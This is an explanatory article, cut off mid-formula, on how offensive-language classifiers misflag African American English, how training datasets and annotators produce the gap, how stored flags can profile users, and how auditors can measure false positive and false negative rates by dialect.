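# Dialect gaps in offensive language classifiers and the risk of profiling users

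## How a misread dialect becomes a false record about a person

An offensive language classifier is a model that labels a text as offensive or not, or gives it a score that an operator compares with a threshold. Social media companies, news sites and app developers use these models because people post far more than human moderators can read. The models wrongly flag text in some dialects more often than text in the standard variety, the form of a language that schools teach and official documents use. Researchers have documented this best for African American English (AAE), a dialect common among Black Americans, though not all of them speak it and some other people do. One wrong flag may only delay a comment. But if the platform keeps its flags with the account, repeated errors create a false record of the writer's behavior, from which someone could also guess the writer's ethnicity or origin.

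### From a text to a flag

Most classifiers score one message at a time. OpenAI, for instance, offers developers a free moderation model that accepts text or images. For each of thirteen categories, such as harassment, hate and violence, it returns a true-or-false verdict and a score between 0 and 1. It also returns one overall flag. The score is the model's confidence that the text belongs in the category. A harassment score of 0.9 indicates more confidence than a score of 0.5, not worse harassment. An operator who averages an account's scores and calls the result "severity" is therefore making a mistake even if the classifier handles dialect correctly.

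Someone has to choose the threshold above which a score counts as a flag. *Toxic Comments*, an older help page for the Coral Project's commenting software, gives a default of 0.8. A commenter whose text scores higher gets a warning and a chance to rewrite it. If the new version still scores above 0.8, the software holds it for a moderator, who sees the score and accepts or rejects the comment. A site that chose 0.9 would publish some of those comments immediately.

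A single toxicity threshold treats groups of users differently if their scores already differ. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) ran a publicly available toxicity model on 10,000 tweets probably in AAE and 10,000 probably in Standard American English. The tweets were sorted with a dialect estimator, a model that gives the probability that a text belongs to a given dialect. The mean toxicity score was 0.28 for the AAE tweets and 0.15 for the others. The model flagged a larger share of the AAE tweets at every threshold except the extremes, where it flags everything or nothing. Ghimire counts every flag as an error, which assumes that all 20,000 tweets were harmless, but concedes that some may not have been. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the model flags AAE tweets more often, but weaker evidence that it wrongly flags them more often.

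### Offensive, toxic, hateful

A flag's meaning depends on the label behind it, and the labels differ more than their everyday senses suggest. Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting the Type and Target of Offensive Posts in Social Media*, count a tweet as offensive if it contains any profanity or a targeted offence. By that definition, someone who swears in relief when a bad experience ends has posted offensive language. Perspective, a scoring service from Google's Jigsaw unit, predicts toxicity, which Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment likely to make someone leave a discussion. Hate speech is a narrower label. Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, define it as language that expresses hatred towards a targeted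 group or is intended to demean, humiliate or insult its members.

Vocabulary alone can make a text offensive, while toxicity depends on the likely effect on other people in the conversation, and hate speech requires a target group. Researchers mix these terms up. In *Automatic Identification of Harmful, Aggressive, Abusive, and Offensive Language on the Web*, Balayn, Yang and colleagues (2021) checked how 184 computer science papers used such terms and found ambiguity in 58% of the papers.

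Confusing offensive language with hate speech matters once the label attaches to a person. Davidson and colleagues collected about 25,000 tweets containing terms from a hate speech lexicon and had at least three people label each one. The majority label was offensive for 76% of the tweets and hate speech for only 5%. A system that stored both kinds as "hate" would mislabel about fifteen of every sixteen tweets it recorded. The coders had looked only at tweets, but Davidson and colleagues warn that merging the categories makes us "erroneously consider many people to be hate speakers".

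### Why a dialect is not faulty standard language

A dialect is a variety of a language that a regional or social group shares, with its own regular grammar, vocabulary and spelling habits. The line between a dialect and a separate language is mostly social and political. Swedish and Norwegian speakers generally understand each other, while speakers of different Chinese "dialects" often cannot. The Linguistic Society of America gave that example in its *Resolution on the Oakland "Ebonics" Issue* (1997), passed after a Californian school board drew worldwide ridicule for proposing to take African American English (AAE) into account in its teaching. The society called AAE "systematic and rule-governed like all natural speech varieties" and rejected descriptions of it as slang or broken English.

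Habitual "be" is one of two features that show how AAE grammar follows rules. "Sue be singing" means that Sue usually sings. To say that she is singing now, a speaker can use "Sue singing" or "Sue is singing". Habitual "be" also works with other predicates. The *Survey chapter* on AAE in the Atlas of Pidgin and Creole Language Structures translates "Sue be at the grocery store" as "Sue is often at the grocery store". "Correcting" the "be" to "is" changes the meaning of the sentence.

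The other feature is the dropped copula, or linking verb "be". Green's *Predicative noun phrases* gives both "She a teacher" and "She is a teacher" as good AAE sentences. Pullum's *African American Vernacular English Is Not Standard English with Mistakes* explains that the verb must stay if it is in the past tense, goes with "I", is stressed, is negative, begins a clause, ends a phrase, or marks a habit. The verb therefore stays in "I'm all right" and at the end of "Couldn't nobody say what color he is". Russian and Arabic also let speakers leave out the copula under similar conditions. "She be telling people she eight", a sentence recorded by the linguist Lisa Green, follows both rules. The "be" has to stay because the telling is a habit, while the "is" before "eight" can go because it is present tense, unstressed and third person.

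Neither feature is insulting. One sentence pair in Ghimire's demonstration is "She is at the library studying" and "She at the library studying", and a sound classifier should score them alike. But classifiers rely on statistical associations between word patterns and the labels in their training data, not on a grammar of AAE. If most training texts with a given pattern were labeled "offensive", the pattern itself can raise the score.

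People also vary in how much AAE they use. It is the native variety of some speakers, while others use it only in certain close networks, so one account may contain messages in both AAE and the standard variety. Dialect therefore describes a message more reliably than it describes the person who wrote it.

### How good accuracy hides a gap

Suppose a platform tests its classifier on 10,000 texts, 9,000 by writers of the standard variety and 1,000 by writers of AAE. A tenth of the texts in each group are offensive.

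| | Standard variety | AAE | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive, flagged (right) | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| Offensive, missed (wrong) | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Inoffensive, flagged (wrong) | 243 | 108 | 351 |
| Inoffensive, passed (right) | 7,857 | 792 | 8,649 |
| Accuracy | 95.3% | 87.2% | 94.5% |
| False positive rate | 3% | 12% | 3.9% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The false positive rate is the share of inoffensive texts that the classifier wrongly flags. It is 3% for the standard variety (243 of 8,100 texts) and 12% for AAE (108 of 900). The false negative rate is the share of offensive texts that the classifier misses. It is 20% for both groups, with 180 of 900 texts missed in one and 20 of 100 in the other. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are right.

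A vendor could truthfully report an overall accuracy of 94.5% without a buyer learning that the classifier wrongly flags inoffensive AAE texts at four times the usual rate, because there are too few AAE texts to change the total much. Of the 188 flags on AAE texts, 108 (57%) are wrong, compared with 243 of 963 (25%) for the standard variety.

Reporting accuracy separately for each group can still hide how often a classifier wrongly labels inoffensive texts as offensive, because a group's test texts may include very few inoffensive ones. One classifier that Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) tested in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* was more accurate on AAE tweets (94.3%) than on tweets from the "White-aligned" comparison group (87.5%). Yet it wrongly labeled 46.3% of the non-offensive AAE tweets as offensive, against 9.0% in the comparison group.

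Flag rates can't replace false positive rates either. In the table, the classifier flags 10.7% of standard texts and 18.8% of AAE texts, a ratio of less than two, while the false positive rates differ fourfold. With other proportions of offensive texts, the flag rates could exaggerate the gap instead. Ghimire's assumption that every tweet was harmless matters because a flag rate equals the false positive rate when none of the texts are offensive.

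Raising a classifier's threshold reduces wrong flags but misses more abuse, so an auditor needs both the false positive rate and the false negative rate. A classifier that never flags anything in a language has a false positive rate of zero there and protects nobody who uses that language. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested five open systems in eleven languages and found a milder form of this problem, in which the language a system handled worst could look the most fairly treated if one counted only false positives. Two of the three work for an online safety company, but that does not affect the arithmetic.

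Both rates also depend on someone's judgment of which texts are offensive. Balayn and colleagues review psychological research that found a reader's gender, ethnicity, education, age and experience of prejudice all affect how offensive a text seems. "Inoffensive" in such a table therefore means inoffensive to the people who labelled the test set, so an auditor should find out who they were.

### The chain from training data to a person

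A dialect gap can harm someone through their record only if five things happen, and auditors have to test each one separately.

1. *Unrepresentative data.* The language in the training set, or the judgement of the people who labelled it, does not match that of the people on whom the operator uses the classifier. This mismatch is a representativeness gap.
2. *Unequal errors.* The classifier makes more mistakes on one group's texts. Evidence from a public collection of tweets is a reason to suspect this on a given platform, but only a test on that platform's own messages, at its own threshold, can establish it.
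3. *Flags stored by account.* The operator writes the flag or the raw score to a database under the user's identity. The auditor needs to know how long it stays there, and whether it disappears when a moderator overturns it.
4. *A judgement about the person.* A rule or an employee turns the stored flags into a statement such as "repeat offender", or into a risk score.
5. *A consequence.* The operator suspends the account, limits its reach, refers it to somebody else, or treats its next message with more suspicion.

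A misread comment leads to a false record about a person only if every step in between happens. A platform whose classifier has a large dialect gap delays people's posts unfairly, but it builds no record of them if it discards each flag once a moderator has dealt with the comment. A platform with a modest gap could do much more damage if it suspends accounts after three flags. Unequal errors alone therefore do not prove that anyone lost an account because of them.

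There is much more evidence about the datasets and the classifiers' errors than about what happens to users afterwards. Outsiders can download the datasets and run the models, but companies hold the account histories and enforcement rules internally. Few researchers have studied the question from the privacy side. *NLP Privacy Risk Identification in Social Media (NLP-PRISM)* (Goswami, Naveen Kumar and Das, 2026) reviewed 203 papers and found that only 4% dealt with data visibility and profiling risks. Suppliers do describe the later steps as ordinary uses of their products. OpenAI suggests using the scores for logging and audit trails, and lists "intervening with accounts that submit flagged content" among the things developers can do with the results. It also tells developers to treat scores as signals for their own policy and not as automatic blocking decisions. The documentation cannot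 show how many developers keep account histories or follow this advice.

### Two harms of profiling

User profiling means automatically processing a person's data to evaluate them or predict things about them. A platform that counts flags per account and ranks users by the total is profiling them, even if it doesn't use that term. Dialect errors can cause two kinds of harm in such a system.

One error is that the record lists the user as someone who posts offensive messages, when the user wrote inoffensive messages in African American English (AAE). This is a false statement about the user's conduct, like a wrong entry in a credit file, and someone could in principle correct it by rereading the messages.

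The other harm is disclosure of group membership. If a classifier flags one dialect more often, a flag is weak evidence of that dialect. In the hypothetical test above, AAE writers produced 10% of the texts but 188 of the 1,151 flagged ones, so knowing only that a text was flagged would raise a person's estimate of the chance that it was in AAE from 10% to about 16%. Further flags on the same account would raise the estimate more. Predicting a trait from data that does not include it is called attribute inference. Even a correct guess can harm the user, who may never have chosen to reveal the trait. The guess may also be wrong, since plenty of Black Americans do not write in AAE and some people who do are not Black. The user's record would then contain a false ethnicity as well as a false history of offence.

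The two harms need different checks. Re-reading an account's flagged messages and deleting the wrong flags corrects the record of the person's conduct but leaves any raw scores in the database, and those may still differ by dialect. Measuring the error gap also creates a privacy risk, because the auditor has to sort texts by dialect. The auditor can measure the gap without adding a guess about dialect to anyone's record by working on a sample with the account names removed and keeping the dialect labels out of the production database.

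## Checking whose language and whose judgement a training set contains

To judge whether a training set represents African American English (AAE) fairly, an auditor needs to know which of its texts are in AAE. Very few datasets record this. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) lacked a dataset with labels for both toxicity and dialect, so it estimated the dialect of two collections of labelled tweets and counted every tweet in a third collection, of AAE, as harmless. The audit therefore starts with a dialect estimator. The auditor can then ask how the collectors chose the texts, and after that who labelled them and under what instructions. The order matters because a skewed choice of texts can make even careful labels misleading.

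### Estimating dialect from places and words

Much of this research uses an estimator from Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016), *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*. They did not know how any Twitter user spoke, so they began with where people tweeted. From an archive of 16 billion tweets sent in 2013, they took the 90 million whose coordinates fell inside a US census block group, an area that typically has 600 to 3,000 residents. To keep to casual conversation, they dropped retweets, tweets with links and accounts with 1,000 or more followers. That left 59.2 million tweets from 2.8 million people. For each tweet, they looked up the shares of the area's residents who were non-Hispanic white, non-Hispanic Black, Hispanic and Asian, then averaged each share across a person's tweets. Someone who tweeted equally often from an area that was 80% Black and one that was 20% Black would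 get a figure of 50% Black.

They then fitted a model with four "topics", one for each census category. A topic here is only a list of words with a probability for each. The model treats every word in a tweet as a draw from one of the four topics, and assumes that the mix of topics in a tweet resembles the author's census figures without having to match them. To fit the model, a program goes through all the words again and again and reassigns each one to a topic at random. The chance of each topic is proportional to

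(how common the word is in the topic) × (n + 10c) / (N + 10)

where N is the number of other words in the tweet, n is how many of those currently belong to the topic, and c is the author's census figure for it. Take a ten-word tweet in which three of the other nine words currently belong to the African American topic. The second factor is 11/19, or 0.58, if the author tweets from places that average 80% Black, and 4/19, or 0.21, if they average 10%. The 10 in the formula is a setting that the researchers chose, and it gives the census figure the weight of ten words. Tweets in their samples averaged 9.4 words, so during training the place counted for about as much as the text.

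Once trained, the estimator can score a tweet that has no location. It starts with equal weights for the four topics and adjusts them based on the words in the tweet. Some spellings shift the weights a lot. For example, "iont" (I don't) is 931 times as likely under the African American topic as outside it, and "talmbout" (talking about) is 810 times as likely.

The estimator counts words and ignores their order, so it can pick up grammar only by association. Habitual "be" before a verb, for example, was 12 times as common in tweets by people it placed at the AAE end as in tweets by people it placed at the white end. It cannot detect the dropped "is" that makes "She at the library studying" AAE, because the sentence contains no word that is rare in the standard variety. An auditor can therefore expect the estimator to miss AAE in ordinary spelling.

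The model also returns probabilities, so an audit needs a cutoff to sort text into groups, usually 80%. Blodgett and colleagues applied the cutoff to users. They kept all the tweets of anyone whose words belonged to the African American topic with a probability of at least 80%, provided that the Hispanic and Asian topics together made up less than 5%, and did the same for the white topic. This gave them 830,000 "AA-aligned" tweets and 7.3 million "white-aligned" ones, together about 14% of the collection. Sap and colleagues applied the 80% cutoff to single tweets instead. A user who writes AAE to friends and standard English to everyone else could be left out of a corpus built the first way, while their AAE tweets would still enter one built the second way.

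Either way, the cutoff discards tweets in the middle of the scale, so any error rate computed afterwards applies only to the two ends. Blodgett and colleagues counted three AAE constructions, including habitual "be", and found them most often in tweets that scored between 0.7 and 0.8, just below the usual cutoff. Tweets above it were shorter, which may explain why the constructions were less common there. It would be sensible to repeat an audit at two or three cutoffs and to ask AAE speakers to read a sample from each side of the cutoff.

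None of this gives the writer's race. The census figure describes the residents of a neighbourhood, and Blodgett and colleagues call it a "rough proxy" for the author. The people who tweeted from an area may also have differed from its residents, since Black and Hispanic people were over-represented among Twitter's early users, as *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing* (2017) points out. Sap and colleagues compared the estimator's scores with the race Twitter users reported in a survey and found a correlation of only 0.21, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. A low correlation is expected because race and dialect overlap only partly, but it makes a high score a poor basis for guessing a writer's race.

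Even the topics' names can mislead. An early version with two topics put Spanish words in the African American one. The version with four put them in the "Asian" topic along with other foreign languages, and that topic's correlation with the census figure was 0.29, compared with 0.83 or more for the other three. Auditors should therefore write "tweets that scored above 80% for AAE", not "tweets by Black users".

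### What the collectors searched for

*SOLID* (Rosenthal, Atanasova and colleagues, 2020) estimates that fewer than 3% of randomly chosen tweets are offensive. A team that labels random tweets spends most of its budget on harmless ones, so most teams search for tweets that are likely to be offensive. *Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) surveyed 135 datasets of hate speech and related abuse and found that 73 had used keywords. The effect on a dialect depends on which keywords are used.

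To build the collection they published in 2017, Davidson and colleagues searched Twitter for terms from Hatebase, a website whose users submit words and phrases that they consider hate speech. They found 33,458 people who had used them, downloaded those people's timelines, 85.4 million tweets in all, and sampled only tweets that contained a listed term. Some of the terms, such as "charlie" and "bird", are mostly harmless. Others are slurs, and the sample includes many tweets with reclaimed slurs, which members of the targeted group use among themselves without hostile meaning, as well as quotations from rap songs.

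This collection includes an AAE tweet about work or dinner only if the tweet contains a listed word. AAE spellings therefore appear in the training data mainly alongside those words, and only about one tweet in six is labelled "neither offensive nor hate speech". The collection has few ordinary AAE tweets from which a classifier could learn that the spelling alone does not make a tweet offensive.

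In *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior*, Founta, Djouvas and colleagues (2018) tried to avoid this. They recorded 32 million tweets from Twitter's public stream over eleven days in 2017, removed spam and tweets not in English, and drew 70,000 at random. They then added 10,000 "boosted" tweets, each with a strongly negative sentiment score and at least one word from two lists of offensive terms, one of them Hatebase again. Marchiori Manerba and Morini, in *Exposing Racial Dialect Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, write that this collection did not start from predefined offensive terms, but that is true only of the random tweets. When Founta and colleagues compared 10,000 tweets of each kind, abusive boosted tweets made up about 35% of the 20,000, and abusive or hateful random tweets about 4%. At those rates, the 10,000 boosted tweets would have supplied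 more examples of abuse than the 70,000 random ones.

The downloaded file may not match this description. Founta and colleagues report 80,000 tweets, with "abusive" making up 11% of annotators' judgements. The copy that Sap and colleagues analysed has 99,996 tweets, 27% of them labelled abusive. The difference may come from the extra boosted data that Founta and colleagues had said they planned to add. An auditor should count the rows and labels in the actual file. *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling* (2020) sorted the tweets in this collection by subject and found two subjects especially common among abusive tweets, one of which was strongly associated with AAE.

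Zampieri and colleagues built the Offensive Language Identification Dataset (OLID) without a slur list. Half of its 14,100 tweets come from political searches, such as "gun control", "MAGA" and "liberals", or are replies to the news site Breitbart. The other half come from searches for "you are", "she is" and "he is", and for tweets that Twitter had marked as unsafe. The collection therefore over-represents arguments about American politics. The team aimed for about 30% offensive tweets, and after a trial they dropped phrases that brought in too few, including "they are". Researchers still train models on OLID, as in *Offensive Language Detection on Social Media Using XLNet* (2025).

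The "unsafe" search is the main concern. Zampieri and colleagues drew evenly from the four non-political searches, so it should have supplied an eighth of the dataset, about 1,760 tweets. Annotators labelled 58.9% of these offensive, a higher share than for any other search, which makes roughly 1,000 of OLID's 4,640 offensive tweets. Outsiders do not know how Twitter's filter worked. If it flagged AAE too readily, this search added a surplus of AAE tweets to OLID, though human annotators still decided their labels.

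Language filtering can also remove texts in a dialect before any search for offensive words begins. Founta and colleagues discarded tweets that Twitter's language detector did not recognise as English. Blodgett and colleagues had found that the 2013 version of that detector assigned 8.4% of AA-aligned tweets to another language, against 5.9% of white-aligned ones. A popular open tool did worse, at 13.2% against 7.6%. Blodgett and colleagues read 300 of the rejected tweets and found only three that were clearly not in English. Twitter may have improved its detector by 2017. Researchers can easily check for this problem by running the dataset's own language filter over the AA-aligned tweets and counting how many it discards.

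Another check is to count the authors in a training set. Waseem and Hovy's widely used collection of about 17,000 tweets is labelled for racism and sexism. Sap and colleagues note that one person wrote 99% of its racist tweets and two people wrote 70% of its sexist ones, so a classifier trained on it could be learning the habits of three accounts. Nobody can run this check on OLID, because Zampieri and colleagues kept no user data.

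The skew has similar effects across collections. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained a classifier on each of five sets of labelled tweets for *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019). All five classifiers tended to classify AAE tweets as abusive at substantially higher rates than tweets in Standard American English.

### How SOLID multiplied OLID's labels

SOLID, by Rosenthal and colleagues, corrects OLID's sampling, but its labels still depend on the judgements in OLID. In 2019 they collected over 12 million tweets by searching for the twenty most common English words, such as "the" and "of", so that a tweet's subject should not affect its chance of being collected. Because there were too many tweets to read, they trained four models on OLID, ranging from a simple count of which words go with which label to BERT, a neural network of the transformer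 type that most current language models use. Each model scored nine million of the tweets, and the average of the four scores became the label. *SemEval-2020 Task 12* (2020) reports the results of a 2020 competition whose organisers gave these data to the participants.

Rosenthal and colleagues chose four models with different designs so that the mistakes of one would not dominate. This helps against mistakes that come from a model's design but does little against mistakes in OLID, because all four models learned from the same labels. Where they learned the same mistake, they agree with each other, and the measure of disagreement that comes with each SOLID label stays low.

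Suppose a seed set of 10,000 tweets includes 100 with a harmless AAE spelling such as "talmbout". Because the collectors searched for offensive tweets, 40 of the 100 contain real insults. The other 60 are harmless to AAE speakers, but annotators who don't know the dialect mark 45 of them as offensive, so 85 of the 100 are labelled offensive. Models trained on this set then label nine million random tweets. People use the spelling just as often in these tweets, but harmlessly nine times out of ten, and the models still flag 85% of the tweets that contain it.

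| | Seed set | Machine-labelled set |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 10,000 | 9,000,000 |
| Tweets with the spelling | 100 | 90,000 |
| Harmless tweets with the spelling | 60 | 81,000 |
| Harmless tweets with the label "offensive" | 45 | 68,850 |

Forty-five human mistakes have led to nearly 69,000 wrong labels, and the share of wrong labels among tweets with the spelling has risen from 45% to about 77%. Correcting the 45 mistakes afterwards would not fix the 69,000, so the team would have to retrain the four models and relabel everything.

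The invented numbers don't measure how large the effect is in SOLID, and there appears to be no published test of SOLID's labels by dialect. Rosenthal and colleagues acknowledge in their ethics statement that the method can expand biases in the seed data and that current techniques of this kind do not solve the problem, which they leave to future work. The five authors did check labels in general by reading 3,215 tweets that all four models had called offensive. They disagreed with the models on 8% of those with high scores and, by the counts in their table, 20% of those with middling scores (their text gives 25%), but they did not split the errors by dialect.

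Other signs point to over-flagging. The models labelled 16% of the training tweets offensive, while Rosenthal and colleagues expect "less than 3%" of random tweets to be offensive. OLID's rule counts any swearing, which surely explains some of the difference. A list of 22 curse words did about as well as BERT on the hardest tweets, and Rosenthal and colleagues conclude that their models probably rely too much on such words. *XD at SemEval-2020 Task 12* (2020) includes a sample of SOLID in which a harmless phrase, "a combination of innocence and corruption", has an average score of 0.691. Rosenthal and colleagues trained their models only on tweets that scored below 0.20 or above 0.70, so they would have narrowly excluded it. A team that split the data at 0.5 would have trained its classifier to treat the phrase as offensive.

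An auditor who meets a classifier trained on SOLID should ask which cutoff its makers used, and whether they needed SOLID at all. Adding it to OLID did not help BERT tell offensive tweets from inoffensive ones, and BERT's score on OLID's test set fell from 0.816 to 0.809, where 1 is perfect. SOLID helped mostly with the finer task of deciding whom an insult targets. To test the labels, an auditor could run the dialect estimator over SOLID, draw a few hundred tweets that score high for AAE and are labelled "offensive", and ask AAE speakers to judge them without seeing the label.

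### The rules and the people behind the labels

A label records a judgement that a particular person made under particular instructions, and the four datasets differ on both.

| Dataset | What earns the label | Labels per tweet | What is known of the labellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLID | Any profanity, insult or threat, even if aimed at nobody | Two, and a third if those differ | Experienced crowd workers who passed test questions; no demographics |
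| Davidson 2017 | "Offensive but not hate speech", beside a definition of hate speech | Three or more | Crowd workers; no demographics |
| Founta 2018 | "Abusive": rude or hurtful language with profanity, including to show intense emotion | Five | 67% male; 48% from Venezuela, 10% from the USA |
| SOLID | OLID's rule, as four models learned it | The average of four model scores | No people for the training data; the five authors for the test data |

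If AAE speakers swear more often in friendly talk, or if their everyday words are on an outsider's list of swear words, OLID's rule alone produces a gap that better annotators would not remove. The definition of "abusive" that Founta and colleagues gave their annotators has the same effect. Davidson and colleagues told their annotators to consider context and not to label a tweet hate speech just because it contained an offensive word. But annotators who followed this instruction could still label the tweet "offensive", and most did.

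Nearly half of the annotators in the Founta collection came from Venezuela, and few people outside the United States grow up hearing AAE. Nobody has shown that these annotators were worse at judging AAE than Americans would have been. Founta and colleagues published who their annotators were, but 78 of the 135 datasets in the survey by Wang and colleagues do not give this information. Quality controls can narrow the range of judgement further. Zampieri and colleagues had six experts label 300 tweets, used some of those as test questions, and discarded the work of anyone who gave too many different answers. This removes careless workers, but it would also remove an AAE speaker who consistently saw some of the test tweets differently from the experts. Majority voting can also discard the judgement of an annotator who knows the dialect, when two who don't know it disagree with them.

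### What Sap and colleagues measured

In 2019, Sap and colleagues ran the dialect estimator over the Davidson and Founta collections and compared each tweet's probability of being AAE with its label. In the Davidson collection, this probability had a correlation of 0.42 with "offensive" and a slightly negative correlation with "hate speech", so annotators there were treating AAE as crude rather than hateful. In the Founta collection, its correlation with "abusive" was 0.35.

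To check whether a single word was responsible, they removed the tweets containing each vocabulary word in turn and recomputed the correlations. Nearly all held, except for the "hateful" label in the Founta collection, where the correlation fell from 0.14 to 0.05 without the tweets containing a reclaimed form of the n-word.

The correlations alone cannot show that annotators misjudged the tweets. The collectors gathered these tweets partly by offensive vocabulary, and the AAE tweets among them may contain more of it. Other figures from Sap and colleagues suggest that sampling plays a large part. Toxicity scores from Google's Perspective service correlated with AAE at 0.31 and 0.45 in the two collections, but at only 0.06 in 100,000 random tweets.

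Sap and colleagues next trained a classifier on each collection and tested it on tweets held back from training. They then applied the classifiers to two outside sets of unlabelled tweets. One was Blodgett and colleagues' collection, which includes estimates of dialect. The other held 5.4 million tweets from 4,132 survey participants who had stated their race, of whom 3,184 were white and 374 were African American.

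| Measure | Training data | AAE tweets or African American authors | White-aligned tweets or white authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly labelled "offensive" | Davidson | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Wrongly labelled "abusive" | Founta | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Average score for "offensive", by estimated dialect | Davidson | 38.7% | 18.5% |
| Average score for "abusive", by estimated dialect | Founta | 24.6% | 11.4% |
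| Average score for "offensive", by stated race | Davidson | 20.0% | 13.5% |
| Average score for "abusive", by stated race | Founta | 10.8% | 7.4% |

The first two rows are false positive rates with the human labels taken as the truth, so they measure how often the classifiers flagged tweets that the annotators had not called offensive or abusive. The classifiers had learned the association between AAE and the label and strengthened it.

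The 46.3% figure needs careful interpretation. Only about 840 of the roughly 3,700 test tweets, across all dialects, were not labelled "offensive". Sap and colleagues do not say how many of these were in AAE, but the number cannot be large. The 840 also seem to include tweets labelled "hate speech", so a few of the errors may be hate speech classified as offensive. The Founta result shows a smaller gap but is firmer, because it rests on roughly 11,000 tweets that were not abusive.

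The last two rows do not depend on the estimator, because users reported their own race. Tweets by African Americans scored about 1.5 times as high as tweets by white people. The ratio for estimated dialect is above two, as expected if the classifier reacts to dialect rather than race and many African Americans tweet mostly in the standard variety. These tweets had no human labels, so the comparison assumes, as Sap and colleagues say, that the average tweet is equally toxic in both groups.

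The classifier was a BiLSTM, an older kind of neural network that reads text word by word in both directions. Transformers have since replaced it in most uses. Sap and colleagues report that in early trials their findings did not depend on the choice of classifier. Later work gives no reason to think that transformers fix the problem. Ghimire tested a transformer and found that, besides the gap in toxicity, it scored AAE tweets 8.8 times as high for "identity hate" on average, although both averages were below 0.05.

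Marchiori Manerba and Morini trained BERT on the Founta collection, where it scored 93.6% on an overall measure of performance. They then used two standard tools to show which words influenced its decisions. The words that contributed most to an "abusive" label were largely insults and swear words, and AAE terms did not clearly stand out. Comparing error rates between dialects is a better check, because an auditor who looks only at influential words could conclude that such a model is sound.

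### Telling annotators who is speaking

Sap and colleagues also tested whether annotators judge tweets differently when told the likely dialect or the author's likely race. They took 1,351 tweets from both collections, spread across dialects and labels, and collected five judgements of each tweet in each of three versions of the task. One group of workers saw only the tweet, another also saw its estimated dialect, and the third saw the tweet with the author's likely race, inferred from the dialect. All workers said whether the tweet was offensive to them and whether it could be offensive to anyone.

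| "Yes" answers for AAE tweets | Tweet only | With dialect | With likely race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could be offensive to anyone | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| Offensive to you | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |

The drop for "anyone" was statistically significant in both groups, but the drop for "you" was significant only among workers who saw the likely race. Sabadin and colleagues take this to mean that part of the problem lies in the annotation rather than the text. This is a fair reading, but the result does not show that annotation is the whole problem. The instructions named a dialect and also told workers that certain words, including the suffix "-ass" and a reclaimed form of the n-word, are harmless in AAE. Workers may therefore have learned something about the dialect or followed an obvious hint about the answer. Sap and colleagues add that people who do not want to seem prejudiced may give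 milder answers, and that about 75% of their workers were white.

The experiment also had no correct labels to compare with. Annotators called fewer AAE tweets offensive, but this is an improvement only if the tweets they cleared were harmless. Nobody trained a classifier on the new labels, so whether relabelling works as a remedy needs a separate test. The method also reduces privacy by attaching a guess about the author's race to each tweet, and the estimator behind that guess is a weak guide to race.

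### Annotators' identities and beliefs

Annotators' ratings can differ because of their attitudes as well as their knowledge of a dialect. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), a follow-up led by Sap, reports two online studies in which participants of varied backgrounds and politics rated posts that contained anti-Black language, AAE or vulgarity. Conservatives, and people with high scores for racist beliefs, tended to rate anti-Black posts as less toxic than other participants did, and AAE posts as more toxic. A classifier trained on a dataset that drew heavily on such annotators would flag Black users' posts and miss the abuse aimed at them. Telling these annotators that a tweet is in AAE might not help, since some of them may already recognise the dialect and dislike it.

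One response is to recruit in-group annotators, people who label texts from their own language community. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) compared how in-group annotators and outsiders labelled emotion, rather than offence, in 875 tweets. In-group annotators generally saw more emotion, but outsiders saw disgust more often in tweets with many AAE features. Agreement among all annotators was low, with a kappa of 0.32, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. The study used the in-group majority as its reference. This is defensible, but an auditor should treat it as a choice, since AAE speakers also disagree with each other.

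An "in-group" annotator may be someone from the group a post is about or someone who knows the dialect it is written in. *ModelCitizens* (2025) uses the first meaning. It recruited annotators from eight groups that are frequent targets of online hate and asked them whether a post would be toxic to the group it concerns. A Black annotator can help decide whether a post harms Black people, but being Black does not establish that the annotator uses AAE or can tell what an AAE writer meant. To judge labels on AAE texts, an auditor needs people who know the dialect, and should ask about that directly instead of inferring it from their race.

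The annotator may also be a language model. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) tested 19 models on pairs of short texts with the same content, one in AAE and one in standard English. The models answered questions about each text, and for some texts the questions covered toxicity. Because only the dialect differs within a pair, a consistent difference in the answers must come from the dialect. The same test would work on human annotators, and it needs no dialect estimator.

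## Measuring the gap in error rates between dialects

To measure how a skewed training set has affected a classifier, an auditor collects texts in each dialect from outside the training set and has people who know the dialect label each one as offensive or not. The auditor then runs the classifier on all the texts at the operator's threshold and compares the false positive and false negative rates between dialects. Most published tests omit one of these steps, usually the human labels, which limits the conclusions they can support.

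The texts should come from the platform being audited, and the harmless ones should be sampled at random. Searching for offensive words turns up harmless texts that resemble abuse, and classifiers tend to make more mistakes on those than on ordinary messages. The labellers should not see the classifier's prediction or the estimated dialect.

An audit that sorts texts by dialect also needs to check that the sorting is accurate. *Data Caricatures* (2025) applied the dialect estimator of Blodgett and colleagues to C4, a large collection of web pages for training language models, and had three native speakers of African American English (AAE) read a sample of the pages it picked out. They found AAE features in 45% of the pages that scored between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23% of those that scored above 0.9. Many of the pages without AAE features were lists of search terms and artists' names. The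 estimator was trained on tweets and may well do better on them. An auditor who used it on other text without reading a sample could end up measuring how a classifier treats such lists instead of how it treats AAE.

### How many texts the test needs

Suppose that a classifier's true false positive rates are 15.4% for AAE and 9.2% for the standard variety. A small sample could easily miss this difference. The usual formula for the number of inoffensive texts needed in each dialect is

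n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

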